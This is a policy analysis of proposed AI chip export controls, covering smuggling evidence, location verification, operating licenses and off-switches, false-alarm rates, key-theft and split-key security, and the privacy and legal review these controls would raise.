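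According to Infobae, Nvidia's October statement that diversion was insignificant referred to what the authorities and the media had found, which depends as much on enforcement as on the amount of smuggling. The two American cases with a stated value total about $460 million. That is less than a tenth of the value of the median estimate for 2024, but about the value of 10,000 chips, the bottom of the range. If the median estimate is right, smugglers delivered more chips in a year than a leading developer typically uses for a large training run. Smuggled chips may therefore matter a great deal to a few Chinese laboratories even if they are a small part of China's total computing capacity.

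This is better evidence than the National Academies committee had in 2018, when even the counts of locked phones were incomplete. Chip smuggling leads to invoices, shipping papers and prosecutions, and the manufacturer knows how many chips it made. But the evidence of harm, which matters most, is thin here too. The closest thing to a link between smuggling and harm is a February 2026 Reuters report, cited in the same letter, in which a US official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the ban. Smuggling does happen, probably on the scale of billions of dollars a year, but any estimate of how much weaker Chinese AI would be without the smuggled chips is still a guess.

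### What the demonstrations of location checks show

Location verification is the only new chip control with real demonstrations. The H100 test used servers rented from Google, and Google may already use location tracking itself. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations who say it tracks its in-house AI chips, and others, across its data centers. Nvidia showed its own location software privately in 2025. An Nvidia official said it would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

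That is good enough for most export cases, in which officials want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. The Action Fund claims an accuracy of about 50 miles, which is much harder to achieve. Light in optical fiber travels 50 miles and back in 0.8 milliseconds, and the chip's signing time and any detours in the cable use up part of that time. A few hundred landmark servers would not put one within 50 miles of every data center. Enforcing the law requires this accuracy only close to a border.

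In all these demonstrations the owner wanted the check to work, and Google was checking itself. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found delay-based software checks feasible and relatively cheap, and predicted that they would help current enforcement. CSET compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred signal checks followed by physical inspections. It expected this combination to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also said that location checks have significant shortcomings, which had received too little attention.

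### The dispute over feasibility

The industry's best-known objection is narrower than people's quotations of it suggest. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), dated March 3, its president, John Neuffer, refused to support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The bill as introduced did mandate an on-chip mechanism, but the text that the House committee adopted three weeks later also accepts company certifications and audits, and nobody calls it infeasible to audit a company by counting its servers.

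Foster, however, says that when he held technical discussions with Nvidia, the company's people reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." He is the only source for this account, nothing in writing supports it, and as a sponsor of the bill he has a reason to remember the conversation favorably. He also said that he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily. But his account fits Nvidia's public actions. The Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia now requires some of its foreign customers to run software that does roughly this.

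An engineer who says "we can do this" and a trade association that says "untested" can both be right. The engineer probably means that the software will return a location when a customer installs it. The trade association can point out that nobody has run such a system on every exported chip, with some owners trying to defeat it. CCIA and other trade groups asked Congress to have the industry and NIST, the federal standards agency, evaluate the technology before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a trap, since the groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. CSET reasonably proposes letting each responsible company choose its own method at first, testing the results, and only then deciding whether to prescribe one. After Nvidia's announcement on November 30, "infeasible" is hard to defend for new chips with cooperative owners, but "untested" is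 still fair for the owners the law targets, who would try to defeat the system.

### Old chips and silent chips

An export rule comes too late for chips that have already left the country. The committee text, as Rehman quotes it, applies to chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the final rule came at the end of 2027, as the June amendment would allow, chips smuggled in 2024 would have been in use for three years, and whoever has them would have no duty under the rule. The text also limits the techniques to those that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so requiring a better method invented in 2028 would depend on the separate power to require stronger mechanisms.

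Legally exported older chips are a smaller problem. In late 2025 Nvidia expected its software to work first on Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support Hopper and the even older Ampere chips. It has since added support for Hopper, but without the signed attestation that makes a report trustworthy. The H100 test suggests that this gap comes from the software rather than the chip.

Chips that never connect are harder to check. Some data centers are air-gapped, with no link to outside networks, so a signal check can't reach their chips. The bill would let the owners use audits or certifications instead. Other chips don't respond because they haven't been installed yet. Huang told the senators that computers shipped to data centers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. If chips wait two months and then run for four years, about 4% of all exported chips are in boxes at any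 time. Smugglers usually divert chips on the way to the buyer, so a smuggled chip may never respond to a check, and a server can't distinguish it from one that is still in its box.

The Megaspeed case involved no signal check. Nvidia investigated its shipments to the company, and Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. A signal check would have flagged every box, whether or not it held chips. It would have helped to set a deadline for each chip's first reply, with an inspection if the deadline passed and the power to open the box.

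### Owners who resist

Carnegie's fourth scenario raises the questions of how hard it is for a suspect to disable access and whether the suspects who matter most would manage it. A location check is easy to disable, because whoever has a smuggled chip can choose not to run the program that replies. Faking a reply from the right country is much harder, but a smuggler needs to do this only to look honest.

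The location check mostly works on owners who have something to lose. A cloud company in Singapore that hopes to buy next year's chips will answer and explain any failure, while a shell company in Malaysia will vanish, as shell companies already do. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, so that the record remains if a company disappears. It also recommends that an independent organization, certified by the Commerce Department's export bureau, run the servers, because a company that profits from the sale shouldn't judge the reply. CNAS framed the check as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China. This sensibly puts the burden on the owner, since a missing reply counts against them. But it works only if someone follows up on missing replies, and the bureau has very few people to do so.

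Knowing where a chip is also doesn't tell a regulator who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The demonstrations don't support the article's conclusion that location tracking isn't feasible at scale, but its example is a good one. Nvidia has begun asking cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. A regulator would have to check those assurances against the cloud companies' customer records.

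### Licenses, workload checks and models

On paper, an operating license works better than any other chip control against a smuggler who stays silent, because silence makes the chip stop. There is no evidence yet that this would work in practice, and the strongest designs have no prototype. A military laboratory would also have years and a large budget to study chips in its own building, and defeating the design once would let it run many of them. Licenses would probably be effective against resellers and small data centers, which couldn't do this. Whether they would work against a capable state, which is what most supporters say they fear, is an open question.

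Workload checks work well when owners cooperate, but Ansari notes that the programs that recognize AI training become less accurate when a customer spreads the training over several providers. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can also split the work among others. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for power readings. These weaknesses are tolerable if the aim is to catch a developer's careless omission in a report, but much less so if a government is trying to detect a secret project.

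Controls on hosted models are the most reliable, because a developer can stop a model on its own servers today and tell immediately whether it has stopped. These controls end once someone steals or publishes the weights.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good check makes mistakes, and the share of its alerts that are false depends on how rare smuggling is. Suppose the United States has exported 1,000,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 2% of them, or 20,000. A check catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration. The check flags 18,000 diverted chips, misses 2,000, and wrongly flags 9,800 of the 980,000 legitimate chips. About 35% of its 27,800 alerts are false.

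Small changes in the assumptions move this share a long way:

| Assumption | Diverted chips flagged | Legitimate chips flagged | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% diverted, one check | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 2% diverted, must fail two independent checks | 16,200 | 98 | 0.6% |
| 0.2% diverted, one check | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 2% diverted, and 4% of legitimate chips flagged because they are in boxes | 18,000 | 39,200 | 69% |

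Repeating the check, as in the second row, is the easiest improvement because it takes a server almost no work. But that row assumes that the two errors have unrelated causes. A data center with a slow connection would fail both checks for the same reason, so the true gain would be smaller. As the third row shows, if the check scared off nine smugglers in ten, most of the remaining alerts would be false, and officials who judged the check by its alerts might conclude that a working control was broken.

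A 35% share of false alerts is acceptable for a check that triggers an inspection, because a mistaken inspection takes only a morning of the owner's time. Police would be pleased if two in three of their searches found something. Smugglers divert chips in batches, sometimes thousands together, while random errors are spread thinly over every data center, so inspectors should visit a site where all 2,000 chips fail before one where 20 of 2,000 do.

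If the same check triggered a shutdown, 9,800 legitimate chips would stop. A cluster of 100,000 would lose about 1,000 of them, enough to interrupt a training run. If the check ran every month and the errors were random, about 11% of all legitimate chips would stop at least once in a year. To keep false shutdowns under 1% of all shutdowns while still catching 90% of the diverted chips, the check could wrongly flag only about one legitimate chip in 5,400. No published test of a location check comes close to establishing an error rate that low, and a test with cooperative owners on good networks couldn't establish one. A failed location check should therefore lead to a question or a visit, and someone should confirm the diversion before any chip stops.

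### How long would the controls last?

How long a chip control works depends on how long its target needs the chips it covers. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A location check on Nvidia's exports would not have covered them, because they were not Nvidia's chips. Chinese manufacturers also reportedly planned in 2025 to triple their output of AI chips within a year. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer at the time that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could make, which is why smugglers bothered with them. When that stops being true, buyers can turn to other suppliers, and the location check will apply to chips that few people want to smuggle.

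Chip controls can work for longer than encryption controls could, because anyone could write an encryption program, or download one from a country without a mandate, in an afternoon, while a competitor to TSMC takes many years to build. They won't work indefinitely, though, and designs that are slow to develop may use up most of the time available. Ansari observes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as metering on the chip, need about as long to develop and spread as the concentration of chip manufacturing is likely to last. A location check in software could be running in a year or two and provide most of its benefit before that concentration ends. An operating license built into new circuits would arrive in the 2030s and might take effect just as its targets no longer needed the chips.

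Rules based on the size of a training run will eventually cover too many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones unless officials keep adjusting the threshold. If the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a threshold that only the leading developer reached this year would in two years cover developers whose runs are one-sixteenth the size of the largest, and regulators would have many more reports to read. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, can produce a capable model without a large run.

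### How well Question 1 transfers

All four elements of the Academies' Question 1 apply to chips with few changes, but supporters have mostly not answered the second, which asks what scale, speed and reliability the objective requires. Without an answer, nobody can say whether a 90% catch rate is good. Making smuggling expensive requires only leads and some inspections. Keeping any Chinese laboratory from assembling 100,000 advanced chips requires a far higher catch rate, and soon, because the 2,000 chips that the check misses in the example come from one year of hypothetical trade, and missed chips would accumulate.

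Question 1 covers how often an approach succeeds but not how often it accuses the wrong person, because the committee mostly had in mind a case where a court had already identified the suspect and the only uncertainty was whether the phone would open. A chip control tests every owner, suspected or not, so Question 1 should also cover its false-alarm rate and what happens after an alarm.

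## Would the controls make chips and data centers less secure?

A control that catches smugglers could still do more harm than good if it gave hackers a new way into every chip. The reworded Question 2 is how a control would affect the security of the chip, the data on it and every data center with the same design. The National Academies committee wanted evaluators to weigh the risk a proposal adds against the risks a device already has, and AI chips are not perfectly secure today. Several of the proposed controls would keep their keys in a protected area of the chip. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways into SGX, Intel's version of such an area. Nvidia's version is meant to keep cloud customers apart and doesn't protect the chip from someone with physical access to it.

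### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

Critics of chip controls are applying an argument from the encryption debate. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and thirteen other computer scientists and security experts responded to demands from the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and phones. They expected three problems. Companies would have to give up forward secrecy. Access functions would make software more complicated, leaving more errors for attackers to find. Key holders would become targets, because a thief who stole the keys would have the same access as the police.

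Forward secrecy protects recorded messages, so it has no counterpart in a location check or an operating license. The problems of complexity and concentrated targets also apply to these controls, and Abelson and colleagues supported them with real cases. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access function of a Vodafone telephone switch. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

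The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes the fullest version of this case against chip controls, writing about the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025. It points out that American agencies, armed forces and hospitals use the same chips as foreign buyers. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive chips are and might also use it to disable them, which could cost lives if a hospital's systems had no backup. The center adds that older chips could keep a flaw long after it was fixed in newer ones.

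The history of encryption export controls supports the point about old chips. In the 1990s, US rules allowed the export only of products with deliberately weak encryption keys. Web software kept supporting these keys after officials relaxed the rules, because website owners did not want to lose visitors with old programs. In 2015, some fifteen years after the change, researchers found that an attacker could force some up-to-date programs to fall back on the weak keys, so the old export control was still weakening American security.

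Like Nvidia, the center also cites the Clipper Chip, but the flaw that Blaze found in it did not expose anyone's calls, so the Greek wiretaps are a much better precedent.

Chips in the United States are also less exposed than the center suggests, because the June 2026 amendment exempts them. A company could install location software only on the chips it exports. But the circuits for a built-in operating license would also end up in American data centers unless the manufacturer designed two versions of the chip.

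### Signals that leave a chip and commands that enter it

In the Greek case, the attackers misused a call-copying function that was already built into the telephone switch. What an attacker can do with a chip control likewise depends on what the control is designed to do.

A location check sends out a signal. Someone who stole everything it produced would learn roughly where the chips were, which would help a spy or a competitor but wouldn't stop any chips. A shutdown command is sent to the chip, so an attacker who had the key for that command could stop chips without finding a flaw, by using the function as designed. To do the same damage through a location check, he would need to find a programming error that let him take over the chip or its server, and then write software to exploit it.

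The Center for AI Safety Action Fund relies on this difference in its reply to Nvidia. It says location software would be open and under the owner's control, would use the authenticated channels chips already have for attestation, and could not slow a chip or turn it off. It defines a backdoor as hidden and undocumented, and concludes that the software would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities".

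The Action Fund is right about the software's purpose. But its definition of a backdoor proves little, because the danger in Greece came from an official function. The claim about hardware also doesn't cover the software, where errors would probably be. A location check only sends out a signal, but it has to receive a random number before it can reply, so some program must accept messages from outside. Heartbleed, one of the worst flaws in the history of the web, was in this kind of routine, which repeated a short message to show that a connection was still alive. The programmer had left out a basic check on the message's length. Abelson and colleagues report that the error went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft.

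A location check is therefore low-risk only if its code is short and public and runs apart from the programs that handle customers' data. Those conditions are easy to meet for a program that signs one number, but harder for a broad monitoring tool such as Fleet Intelligence.

An expiring license doesn't need a shutdown command, but an attacker can still stop chips by blocking renewals. Suppose each license lasts 30 days, owners renew on the last day, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. An attack that kept the issuer offline for 10 days would stop a third of the licensed chips, and the attacker wouldn't have to touch a chip or steal a key. If every owner renewed 15 days early, the same attack would stop none. The danger is manageable, but only if the issuer is as hard to knock offline as the data centers that depend on it.

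### One chip or all of them

The table assesses the AI controls using the two general questions from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group, one about a single device and the other about many devices.

| Control | Can an attacker compromise one chip through it? | How many at once? | What would a thief gain? | Could anyone detect and reverse the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and declarations | No | None | A list of sites and chips | Hard to detect, and nobody can take the list back |
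| Location check | Yes, by extracting its key | One per key, though the records cover all | False replies, or a map of chips | The checker can reject a key it knows to be stolen |
| Expiring license | Yes, by disabling its security blocks | All, with the issuer's key | Licenses for smuggled chips | Hard to detect, and perhaps irreversible |
| Shutdown command | Yes, with the key | All | The power to stop data centers | Obvious after use, and reversible only before it |
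| Existing usage counters | Yes, through the firmware | One data center at a time | False totals, or a competitor's | Sometimes, by comparing totals with power use |
| Enclosed guarantee processor | Yes, by opening the enclosure | All, with the key that approves rules | New rules for every chip | Only if owners can see which rules are in force |
| Hosted model | No chip involved | Every user of the model | The weights, or users' requests | The company can close the gap but not recover copies |
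| Weights locked to approved chips | Yes, by breaking the protected memory | Every copy of that model, with the key | The weights | Nobody can recover a stolen copy |

The specificity principle is that a way into one device should open only that device. A location check in which each chip signs with its own key meets this principle only if the factory keeps no copies of the keys. In 2011, thieves stole secret values that the security company RSA had used to set up the small devices its customers' employees logged in with. Ansari notes that factories fuse keys into Nvidia's H100 chips during manufacture. If the manufacturer kept a file of those keys, one theft would let a smuggler sign as any chip. This risk disappears if each chip generates its own private key and the factory records only the public one, so a regulator should ask which method a company uses.

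The records of the location checks also need protection. Chinese agents once hacked Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the American authorities were watching. The results of location checks would attract hackers for a similar reason, because a list of failed checks would show a smuggling network which of its shell companies were under suspicion. A thief could copy the list without changing anything, and the checker might never find out.

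Theft of a license issuer's private key would be even harder to notice. The thief could create licenses on his own computer and give them to owners of smuggled chips. The issuer would see only that those chips had stopped requesting renewals, as they would if they had broken down. Theft of a shutdown key would become obvious as soon as the thief used it, but by then the chips would have shut down.

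Cancelling a stolen key requires the chip owner's cooperation. If a shutdown key leaked, honest owners would quickly install a replacement, since they would be the victims. But the owner of a smuggled chip would refuse to replace a leaked licensing key, because the leak keeps his chip running. Petrie's design stores the public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Even if the factory included spare keys, somebody would have to tell each chip that the old one was no longer valid, and a smuggler could withhold that message. The theft of a licensing key would therefore probably end the control for good on every chip that smugglers already had.

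### Factories, insiders and a technician with a grudge

Sabotage during design, packaging or manufacturing is a more serious danger than physical attacks on finished chips, because a single change would affect a whole production run. Ansari argues that even a state with specialized laboratories could not edit or probe thousands of finished chips one by one.

Such sabotage is already possible, since the chips pass through many hands before they reach a buyer, but an off-switch would make it easier. A saboteur now has to design a hidden circuit that can stop the chip, which takes space and might show up in tests. If the chip had an off-switch, he would only need to add his own public key beside the real one. The chip would accept genuine commands and pass every test, but it would also accept his commands. Open-source designs would let outsiders check the plans, but someone would still have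 to check that the factory had followed them. A location check would be of very little use to the same saboteur, because getting a chip to sign messages for him would only reveal where it is.

The more often people use a key, the greater the danger from insiders. The National Academies committee expected tens of thousands of requests a year to unlock phones, and warned that a company might have to authorize more staff to handle them. Renewing the licenses of a million chips every month would mean 12 million renewals a year, or about 23 a minute. No official could review each one, so a computer would have to issue them automatically. An insider who added a few hundred smuggled chips to the approved list would be very hard to spot.

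In the individual misuse scenario, the attacker has access to just one data center. A dismissed technician could already cut the power or smash the chips, so most controls add nothing to what he can do. The enclosed guarantee processor might be an exception, because its sensors can permanently disable a chip by blowing tiny fuses if they detect that someone is opening the enclosure. If a change in voltage or temperature could also set off the sensors, a technician with access to the building's power or cooling system could destroy thousands of chips in an afternoon without opening any enclosures. The designers would need to test for this, and an honest owner would want to see the results.

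Some mechanisms would make data centers safer. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypting the connections between chips would also help protect a model's weights from theft, as would locking the weights to approved chips. They also concede that mechanisms must withstand skilled and well-funded attackers, and that successful attacks could cause serious harm if AI runs essential services. Under the focus principle, a control must not appreciably reduce the public's security. A short location program would probably meet that standard, and encrypted connections might well leave honest owners more secure. A system that let one key holder stop every chip would almost certainly fail, for the same reason the Carnegie group rejected central stores of phone keys.

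### Do firmware keys already create the same exposure?

Supporters of off-switches have a good reply in Ozzie's argument about phones. An H100 runs new firmware only if it has a valid signature, so someone with the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that stopped the chip or leaked its data. Chip owners already face that risk, so a licensing key held with equal care might seem to add little to it.

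The National Academies committee found an important difference between the key that signs a phone's updates and a key for exceptional access. A thief with the signing key must also write malicious software, which takes considerable skill if it is to work on many devices and survive later updates, while a thief with the exceptional-access key can open a phone as soon as he has it in hand. The difference is much the same for chips. A thief with a firmware key has to write the firmware and get it onto the chips, usually through their owners. A thief with a licensing key can produce a working license in minutes, and one with a shutdown key can use it immediately on every chip he can reach over a network.

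Companies also do not reliably protect firmware keys. Abelson and colleagues point out that Stuxnet and Duqu 2, two well-known pieces of malicious software, relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies. This weakens Ozzie's argument, which assumes that companies have learned to protect such keys.

Even if they had, one exposure would not justify another. If a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting the firmware key and a separate 1% chance of getting a licensing key, adding the licensing key raises the yearly chance of losing at least one from 1% to about 2%. Supporters may think this is worth it, but they can't claim that it adds no risk. Ozzie's argument works better for location checks delivered by an update. These would use the existing firmware key and the private key already in the chip, so they would add code but no new master key.

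If controls arrive by update, data center operators may skip updates that might contain a new restriction and miss the security fixes that come with them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group had a similar fear that phone users who distrusted updates would skip them. Firmware transparency would partly remedy this by letting owners confirm that they have received the standard update and not a special version made for them. Phone investigators would dislike such transparency because it would reveal a secret update for one suspect, but chip regulators have no such reason to object, since the rules they want to enforce are public and apply to every exported chip.

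### Splitting the key

Security engineers can reduce the danger of a master key by making sure that no single person or office has it. In 2016, Butler Lampson suggested splitting an escrowed key under a "k out of n" model. A phone's encryption key would be sealed so that *n* trusted agents each held a piece, and any *k* of them could combine their pieces to unlock it. If three of five pieces were required, a thief who stole two could not unlock the key.

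Quorum authorization applies the same idea to a key that signs licenses or shutdown orders. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licenses could require approval from every government in a group, or from a majority of them.

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance per year of losing their piece to a thief, and that these chances are independent. With a single holder, the chance of theft is simply 5%. With three of five, the thief has to succeed against at least three:

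10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Requiring four of five lowers the chance to about 0.003%. But holders are sometimes ill, offline or on strike. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, two or more will be missing about 2.3% of the time, which blocks a four-of-five system.

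| Approvals needed | Yearly chance of theft | Share of time blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A delay of a few days hardly matters for an order to stop a smuggled chip, so requiring approval from four of the five holders would be sensible for shutdown orders. License renewals are different because chips stop working without them. An attacker could halt all renewals by knocking any two holders offline under a four-of-five rule, but would have to knock out three under a three-of-five rule. Requiring more approvals makes it harder for a thief to issue orders but easier for an attacker to block renewals.

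Abelson and colleagues doubted that split keys could work for the police, who want access quickly and at any hour. License renewals are more predictable than police requests, but a million a month are far too many for five holders to approve individually. The holders could instead meet once a month to approve a temporary key for the computer that issues the licenses, and a thief who stole that key could use it for a month at most. Each security block on the chip would then have to check two signatures instead of one. Ansari already considers the budget of about 40,000 transistors per block tight once designers add defenses against physical attack.

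The figures in the table are also far too optimistic, because real failures are not independent. The five holders would probably use the same software, buy their secure storage from one of a few suppliers, and receive the same forged email. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a common flaw that exposes all five at once. The chance of theft under three of five then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four or even five approvals only lowers it to 1%, and adding holders who share the flaw doesn't help. An attacker might also alter the computer that prepares the orders instead of stealing keys, so that honest holders unknowingly approve the wrong order.

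Thefts can also add up. The 0.12% is based on holders replacing their pieces every year, which makes a piece stolen in one year useless in the next. If they never replaced their pieces and never noticed the thefts, each piece would have a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the thief would have about a 32% chance of holding at least three. With yearly replacement, the thief's chance over ten years is a little over 1%. Regular replacement therefore matters more than the choice between three and four approvals.

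Lampson argued that the added risk would be small compared with the risks computers already face, but he acknowledged that his scheme depended on each agent having bug-free computers and trustworthy people to run them. The National Academies committee added that splitting a key makes a system more complicated, which brings new risks. Ansari rates shared control of AI training runs as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or decided what should happen when a key holder doesn't respond. A split key would still be much safer than a single one. It would make a dangerous power harder to steal, but it would not reduce that power, and the key holders could still agree to abuse it.

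### How well Question 2 transfers

Question 2 needs less rewording than Question 1 did. It distinguishes harm to one device from harm to everyone, and the location check and the off-switch differ in just this way. The committee's questions about stolen credentials cover the scale of abuse, detection and cancellation, and they apply to a chip's signing keys almost word for word.

The committee was mostly worried about someone reading data, but the worst outcome for a data center may be that the machines stop. Evaluators therefore have to ask separately whether someone could read the data and whether the machines could be stopped. They should also ask who must cooperate to cancel a stolen key. The committee could assume that a phone's owner would want the lock repaired, but the owner of a smuggled chip would not.

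Question 2 also raises the committee's problem of measuring security. A 1996 report by the National Research Council recommended that the government test any key escrow scheme at scale before requiring it, and nobody ever ran such a test for communications. Congress could require the same kind of test before mandating chip controls. Researchers could test a location check fairly soon, because they can attack the software on existing chips. They could not test operating licenses built into the hardware until someone had made the chips.

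## Who could be watched or cut off, and who would check the government?

Officials who lawfully hold a key could learn too much about people or stop the wrong machines, even if no thief stole it. Three of the reworded Academies questions deal with this: Question 3 on what officials could learn or do, Question 6 on existing law and policy, and Question 8 on independent checks.

### Whose privacy?

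In the encryption debate, the person with the most to lose was usually the owner of a phone, but a data center involves at least three groups: chip owners, cloud customers, and users of hosted models. For example, a company in Kuala Lumpur might own 20,000 AI chips and rent them to 300 firms, one of which runs a chatbot with five million users. The table shows what each control could reveal about each group.

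| Control | Chip owner | Cloud customer | User of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection or declaration | Sites, and the number of chips at each | Nothing, unless inspectors ask for customer files | Nothing |
| Location check | Each chip's rough location, and any missing replies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Operating license | How many chips run, and perhaps for how long | Nothing, but its work can stop | Nothing, but the service can stop |
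| Cloud company's billing records | Its list of customers | Name, payments, number of chips and hours | Nothing |
| Workload reports | How busy the data center is | Size and timing of each job, perhaps its type | At most, how heavily all users together use the service |
| Monitoring of a hosted model | Nothing | Little, unless it runs the model | Account details and the text of conversations |

Checking an AI chip's location reveals very little about any person. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because a phone travels with its owner and the records show whom she visits and where she worships. An AI chip usually stays in one rack for years. Its location is a business secret, but it is less sensitive than anyone's conversations.

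How much workload reports reveal depends on which jobs they cover. Suppose a rule covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A university with 100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 32 years of nonstop work to reach that threshold, so it would never have to report anything. If the chips reported every job, the regulator would have a running record of the university's research. A verifier needs reports on small jobs only if it suspects that someone has split a large run into pieces, but it could often suspect this.

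The National Academies committee asked whether an approach includes "minimization procedures", rules that require officials to discard information about people who are not targets. In phone surveillance, these rules protect the friends who appear in a suspect's messages. With a chip control, nearly everyone checked is a bystander, so minimization has to happen before the data reaches the government. A landmark server could report only that a chip is in an approved country and delete the reply time. A chip could report that a job was below the threshold without giving its size.

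Huizenga's June 2026 amendment takes the opposite approach to owners. Commerce's record of exported chips could include each chip's "current end-user", a term the amendment doesn't define. Export regulations normally use it for the party abroad that receives and uses the product, which would be the company in Kuala Lumpur. But a firm that rents the chips also uses them, so Commerce could read the term to include all 300 customers.

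### From a warrant to a condition of sale

American police generally need a warrant to search a seized phone. They have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, and the warrant has to say what they may search. The Carnegie principles of authorization and limitation assume this procedure.

Under export rules, by contrast, the government can forbid the sale of a product abroad, so it can also allow the sale on conditions. Those conditions apply to every buyer, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, and no judge reviews the individual case. A buyer who objects can refuse the chip, but there are so few suppliers that the buyer has little real choice.

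Supporters can fairly say that suspicionless checks are common wherever a product is dangerous or easy to divert. American courts have limited such checks, and two Supreme Court cases are useful models. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law aimed at car theft. The Court allowed this for closely regulated businesses on three conditions: the government has a substantial interest, it needs to inspect without warrants, and the law substitutes for a warrant by telling owners what inspectors may look at and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

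In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because an owner who refused could be jailed without a chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. A cloud company's customer list is quite like a hotel register. The company holds it, but the names belong to other people, who don't know that anyone is asking for them.

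These cases suggest a replacement for the authorization principle. A routine check that the law describes exactly would not need a judge. A demand for customer records would need a neutral reviewer if the company objected. An order to stop a chip or a request to read a conversation would need an independent decision in each case.

Foreign owners might not be able to insist on these safeguards. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, did not protect him. A Malaysian company could therefore have few constitutional objections to a check on its chips in Malaysia. If Congress wants foreign owners to have safeguards, it has to write them into the statute.

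### Which law would apply?

Question 6 starts with legality, which for AI controls depends on the information or action involved. The table lists the American law most likely to apply in each case.

| What officials want | Law that would probably apply | Does a judge normally decide first? |
|---|---|---|
| Location and user of an exported chip | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Chip Security Act if it passes | No |
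| Workload reports from chips abroad | Export Control Reform Act, as a condition of export | No |
| Workload reports from chips in the United States | No general law now requires them | No |
| A cloud customer's name and payment records | Stored Communications Act of 1986, or export law | No, a subpoena is enough |
| A customer's stored files or a user's conversations | Stored Communications Act | Yes, with exceptions for emergencies |
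| An order to stop a chip | No law written for the purpose | No |

President Biden's order, since revoked, required companies to report large training runs under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense. Another president could try that again, or Congress could pass a clearer law. The Stored Communications Act is also old. It probably covers most chatbots, because the companies store messages for their users, but courts have not settled every question about how it applies.

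The protections are therefore strongest for conversations and weakest for shutdowns. This is understandable, since Congress has written laws about reading people's messages for decades, and nobody has yet sold a data center chip that an official can stop. But a legislator who asked only about privacy could easily approve an off-switch, which reveals almost nothing about a company but can put it out of business.

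Question 6 also covers the government's other priorities. The text of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 opens with some of them, calling for American technology to be the foundation of the world's AI systems and for the United States to build goodwill by supplying its allies. A location check might serve both aims if it persuaded officials to approve larger shipments, as predicted in the text. An off-switch seems unlikely to serve either, since an ally would be buying a machine that Washington could stop.

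### What could a cut-off owner do?

A company can lose access to computing if officials or sellers refuse it new chips. If someone builds an operating license or off-switch, its existing chips can also stop working.

If the Commerce Department intends to deny an export license, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a response. The applicant can then appeal a denial to a senior official in the same department. But the applicant is normally the exporter, so the foreign buyer depends on a seller who may not want to argue with the government. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, export law gave Megaspeed no appeal because a private seller had made the decision.

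Going to court is also difficult. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people comment on most federal rules before they take effect and sue over unreasonable decisions. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of that law, and Huizenga's June amendment extends the exemption to the chip rules. The amendment still orders Commerce to publish proposed rules and consult the public, so chip owners could comment, but they generally couldn't challenge the final rules in court as unreasonable. They would have to show that the rules violated the Constitution or that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, which few plaintiffs manage to do.

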